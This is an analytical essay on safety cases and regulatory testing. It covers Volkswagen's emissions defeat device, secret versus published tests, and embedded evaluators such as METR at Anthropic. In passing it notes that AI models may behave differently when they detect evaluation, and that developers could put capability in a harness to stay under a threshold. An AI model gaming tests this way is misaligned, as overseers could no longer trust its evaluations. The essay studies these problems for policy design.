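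The idea of a safety case predates the Piper Alpha disaster. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces it through the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor and the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works. There has not been another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in British waters. But the industry also changed its equipment, training and regulator, so we can't tell from this record how much the safety cases helped.

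Rushby gives a more general reason for the shift. Early safety rules were written after accidents, when investigators found out what had gone wrong and required methods that would prevent a repeat. This works well for building codes, but it doesn't help anticipate new kinds of failure, which matter more as systems become less like their predecessors.

If a rule requires every infusion pump to have a mechanical stop that limits the dose, an inspector can easily check for the stop, and it would be hard to fake. But the rule excludes a pump with a separate dose-counting circuit, even if the circuit is safer, and a company could comply by fitting a stop in the wrong place. A rule that no patient may receive an overdose allows both designs. However, a company can game that rule if the regulator is easy to persuade, and Bishop and colleagues often come across software safety cases in which the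 evidence is only weakly linked to the claim.

One compromise is to standardise the goals and let builders choose their own methods. Bishop and colleagues describe a British civil aviation standard that sets the same top-level goals for any software-based system, including that the specification is valid and that the software implements it correctly. Reviewers can then look for the same few claims each time. Prescribed measurements can also leave designs open, as in the proposal to measure MC/DC on a combined version of the code, however programmers wrote it.

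### Does a safety case look only for good news?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that asking people to argue that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence and ignore contrary evidence. Hawkins connects this confirmation bias with two of her other complaints, that companies write safety cases after finishing the design and treat them as paperwork. Starting late can also make the bias worse by putting the team under more pressure to show that the product is safe.

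Hawkins accepts the criticisms but thinks companies can address them by writing the case differently. His method starts with a claim that the team proposes to investigate, and the team has to challenge the argument each time it adds a layer. His example is an insulin pump. The team splits the claim that the pump is adequately safe into claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, which it takes from a list of known hazards. It then has to ask what could make this step wrong. Someone might point out that the list assumes patients eat regular meals. The team has to deal with that problem, perhaps by changing the pump, before it develops the next layer.

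Independent reviewers later examine the whole case, possibly more than once, and the company updates it when the pump or its use changes. Hawkins also separates arguments about the hazards from arguments for trusting the evidence. Mixing them produces long, rambling documents in which a reader can easily miss an unaddressed hazard. He cites the Nimrod safety case as an example.

This answers the complaint about late paperwork well, but only partly answers the complaint about bias. The people challenging the argument still work on the project, and a tired team could list a few easy objections and move on. With OpenAI's dissenting reports, somebody else does that job, though still an employee of the same company. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simple example and doesn't compare teams that used it with teams that didn't. Researchers could run that comparison by planting known hazards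 in a set of designs, as they have planted faults in avionics software, and counting how many each kind of team finds.

Prescribed evidence is open to the same bias, because an engineer who has to produce a test report can look for conditions in which the product passes. Leveson's objection is therefore a stronger argument for making someone try to prove the system unsafe than for going back to prescribed methods.

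### How did Volkswagen's cars pass the emissions test?

For years, regulators tested a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. This made results easy to compare, but it also made the test easy for the car's software to detect, because the wheels turned while the steering wheel hardly moved.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during tests and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It pleaded guilty to US criminal charges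 in 2017.

Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Two were Volkswagens, which exceeded the limit by as much as 35 times. The third, a BMW, mostly met it. All three models had passed the laboratory test, so passing it didn't distinguish clean cars from dirty ones. The BMW's results also showed that a manufacturer could build a diesel that met the standard without cheating.

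The European Union has since added a road test to the laboratory one. A car carries portable measuring equipment for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorway traffic. The route and traffic vary, so a manufacturer can't tune the car to a fixed pattern of speeds. To allow for measurement error and variation between drives, regulators set a looser limit for the road test. They at first let diesels emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later tightened this.

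Diesels built to pass the road test emit far less nitrogen oxide in ordinary driving than those made just before them. Manufacturers mostly achieved this with better exhaust treatment, which the rule didn't specify. The cost of the extra equipment is probably one reason several companies stopped selling small diesel cars.

Manufacturers can still game the test. The rules limit the temperature, altitude and driving style that count, so a manufacturer can let emissions rise outside those limits. Software could in principle also detect the test equipment on the exhaust. Since 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars already on the market, which makes gaming riskier.

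### What does a secret test cost builders?

A regulator can also keep the test cases secret. Suppose a pump's dose limit fails for one in five patterns of button presses, but the company has tuned the pump to the 20 patterns in a published test. The pump will then pass. If the regulator instead draws 20 patterns at random from a secret collection of 1,000, the faulty pump has about a 1% chance of passing all of them.

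The test patterns won't stay secret if the regulator reuses them. A company that fails will want to know why, and on average four patterns will have caught the fault. It could patch its system's behavior on those four without finding the underlying problem, and would then pass the same test on its second attempt. If the regulator drew new patterns, the company's chance of passing would still be about 1%.

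A drawback of a secret test is that builders can't design for requirements they can't see. A company that knows only that the regulator will test "dosing" might add expensive safeguards it doesn't need, or copy a design that has already passed. Unclear evidence requirements already delay pioneering medical devices, and a secret test could likewise discourage novel designs that would have passed.

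Regulators can avoid most of this drawback by publishing the claim, the threshold and the range of conditions, and hiding only which conditions they will test. For example, they could announce that the dose limit has to hold for any pattern of up to 60 presses a minute. The cheapest way to pass is then probably a limit that works for every pattern, such as the separate circuit. This is much harder for a general-purpose AI model, because nobody can list the range of things people will ask it to do. Publishing the range could also be dangerous if it describes routes to a biological weapon.

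Keeping the test secret would not have caught Volkswagen if regulators had still run it in the same laboratory, because the software recognised the setting and didn't need to know the speeds in advance. A model may likewise behave differently when it picks up signs that it is being evaluated, even if it has never seen the questions. Secrecy stops builders from tuning to particular questions, but the test also has to be realistic to make it harder for the system to detect.

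| Test | Can a company tune to the questions? | Can software recognise the test? | Do builders know what to aim for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published laboratory test | Yes | Easily | Yes |
| Secret questions in the same laboratory | Hardly, if each draw is new | Easily | Only if the regulator publishes the range |
| Varied road drives within published limits | Only to the limits | With difficulty | Yes |
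| Checks on products already in use | Hardly | With great difficulty | Yes, but faults come to light after sale |

Checks on products in use and liability for actual harm are the hardest to game, but neither is enough when the first failure could be catastrophic.

Changing tests also makes results harder to compare. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said AI evaluators' inconsistent methods cause this problem, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She also pointed out that testing a model alone can miss the effect of its harness, the software around it, because a weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one. If a rule tested only bare models, a developer could keep the model under the threshold and put the extra ability in the harness.

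### Does it help to put the judge inside the company?

An outside judge can look for evidence the company didn't select. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes reports that six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

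Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help criminals or competitors, so the company wants evaluators to see it and report their reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but AI companies do give it access and computing credits, which an evaluator could lose if it offended a company.

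Redactions are the main weakness. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage and found the redactions justified on balance. A year later, Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of research acceleration much more heavily, and Brinsa reports METR's view that this left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR still kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

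That assessment began in August, before the October announcement, and Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. The assessment therefore doesn't show how well the predefined categories will work. The categories would limit redactions more if someone other than Anthropic applied them. A second outside body could read the full report and decide only whether each redaction fitted its category.

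Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that publishing as much of the evidence and methods as possible lets other scientists judge the evaluators, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. If evaluators reveal only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well.

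Aviation has a very different kind of inside judge, the manufacturers' employees who do some certification work for the FAA. The agency relies on them because it lacks the staff and they know the aircraft well. Boeing selected and managed these employees itself when it developed the 737 MAX. In a 2016 Boeing survey quoted by the House committee, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

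These employees had legal authority but little independence. METR's staff don't work for Anthropic and can publish, but they can't stop it from training or releasing a model. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison describes METR's access better than its power, because a bank can't make its examiners leave.

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and banned managers from interfering with them. It also stopped the FAA from delegating work on critical new features until the agency had checked the company's assumptions about how pilots would respond. An AI law could similarly let evaluators keep their access when a company dislikes their findings. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support the funding, access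 and independence of embedded evaluators.

### When should a regulator settle the test?

Settling a test early gives builders time to design for it and stops a company from choosing how to score it after seeing the results. For example, a developer could otherwise wait until then to decide whether a refused request counts as a success or a failure. A regulator can get both benefits by settling each test shortly before the stage that produces its results, rather than at the start of the project, as long as the company can still change the design after the test is settled. Bishop and colleagues warn that builders and assessors risk disputes as the project goes on if they haven't agreed on the structure of the claims, so that structure is worth settling first.

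Suppose the evidence for the complex pump costs 60 and comes in three stages: an analysis of the design for 2, a bench test for 8 and a trial with nurses for 50 (these figures are invented). A company that learns from the analysis that its design won't work has spent 2 instead of 60 and can try another, which makes ambitious designs less risky to attempt.

Dividing the evidence into stages also makes it cheaper to gamble on a bad product. If a bad pump has a 30% chance of passing each stage, it has a 2.7% chance of passing all three, whether the stages are run together or one at a time. But a company that stops at the first failure expects to spend only 8.9. Submitting the bad pump is then worthwhile if approval is worth more than about 330, compared with about 2,200 if the company had to pay for all three stages at once. A regulator that uses stages may therefore need stricter tests or an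 upfront fee.

Committing early to a test does the most harm when the test becomes outdated and companies have adapted to it. Europe's old laboratory test for cars was last updated in 1997 and stayed in use for another 20 years. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that new cars' real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. Much of the increase in this gap came from legal ways of preparing cars for the test.

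AI tests could become outdated much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Cotra thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to check and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She would rather outsiders produce much more evidence first, with shared standards as the eventual aim.

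That is a good argument against fixing a pass mark for such tests now, but a regulator could still specify who judges, what they may see and when they report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, assessed whole companies, including their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically instead of tying it to releases. A company can't easily avoid a regular assessment by keeping a powerful model unreleased, and evaluators can bring better tests each time.

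Frequent changes also have a drawback, because builders have little reason to invest in passing a test that may soon disappear. Europe's road test applied to new types of car from September 2017 and to all new cars two years later, which gave manufacturers time to redesign existing models. AI developers would release several generations of models in two years, so a test announced that far ahead might be obsolete before it took effect.
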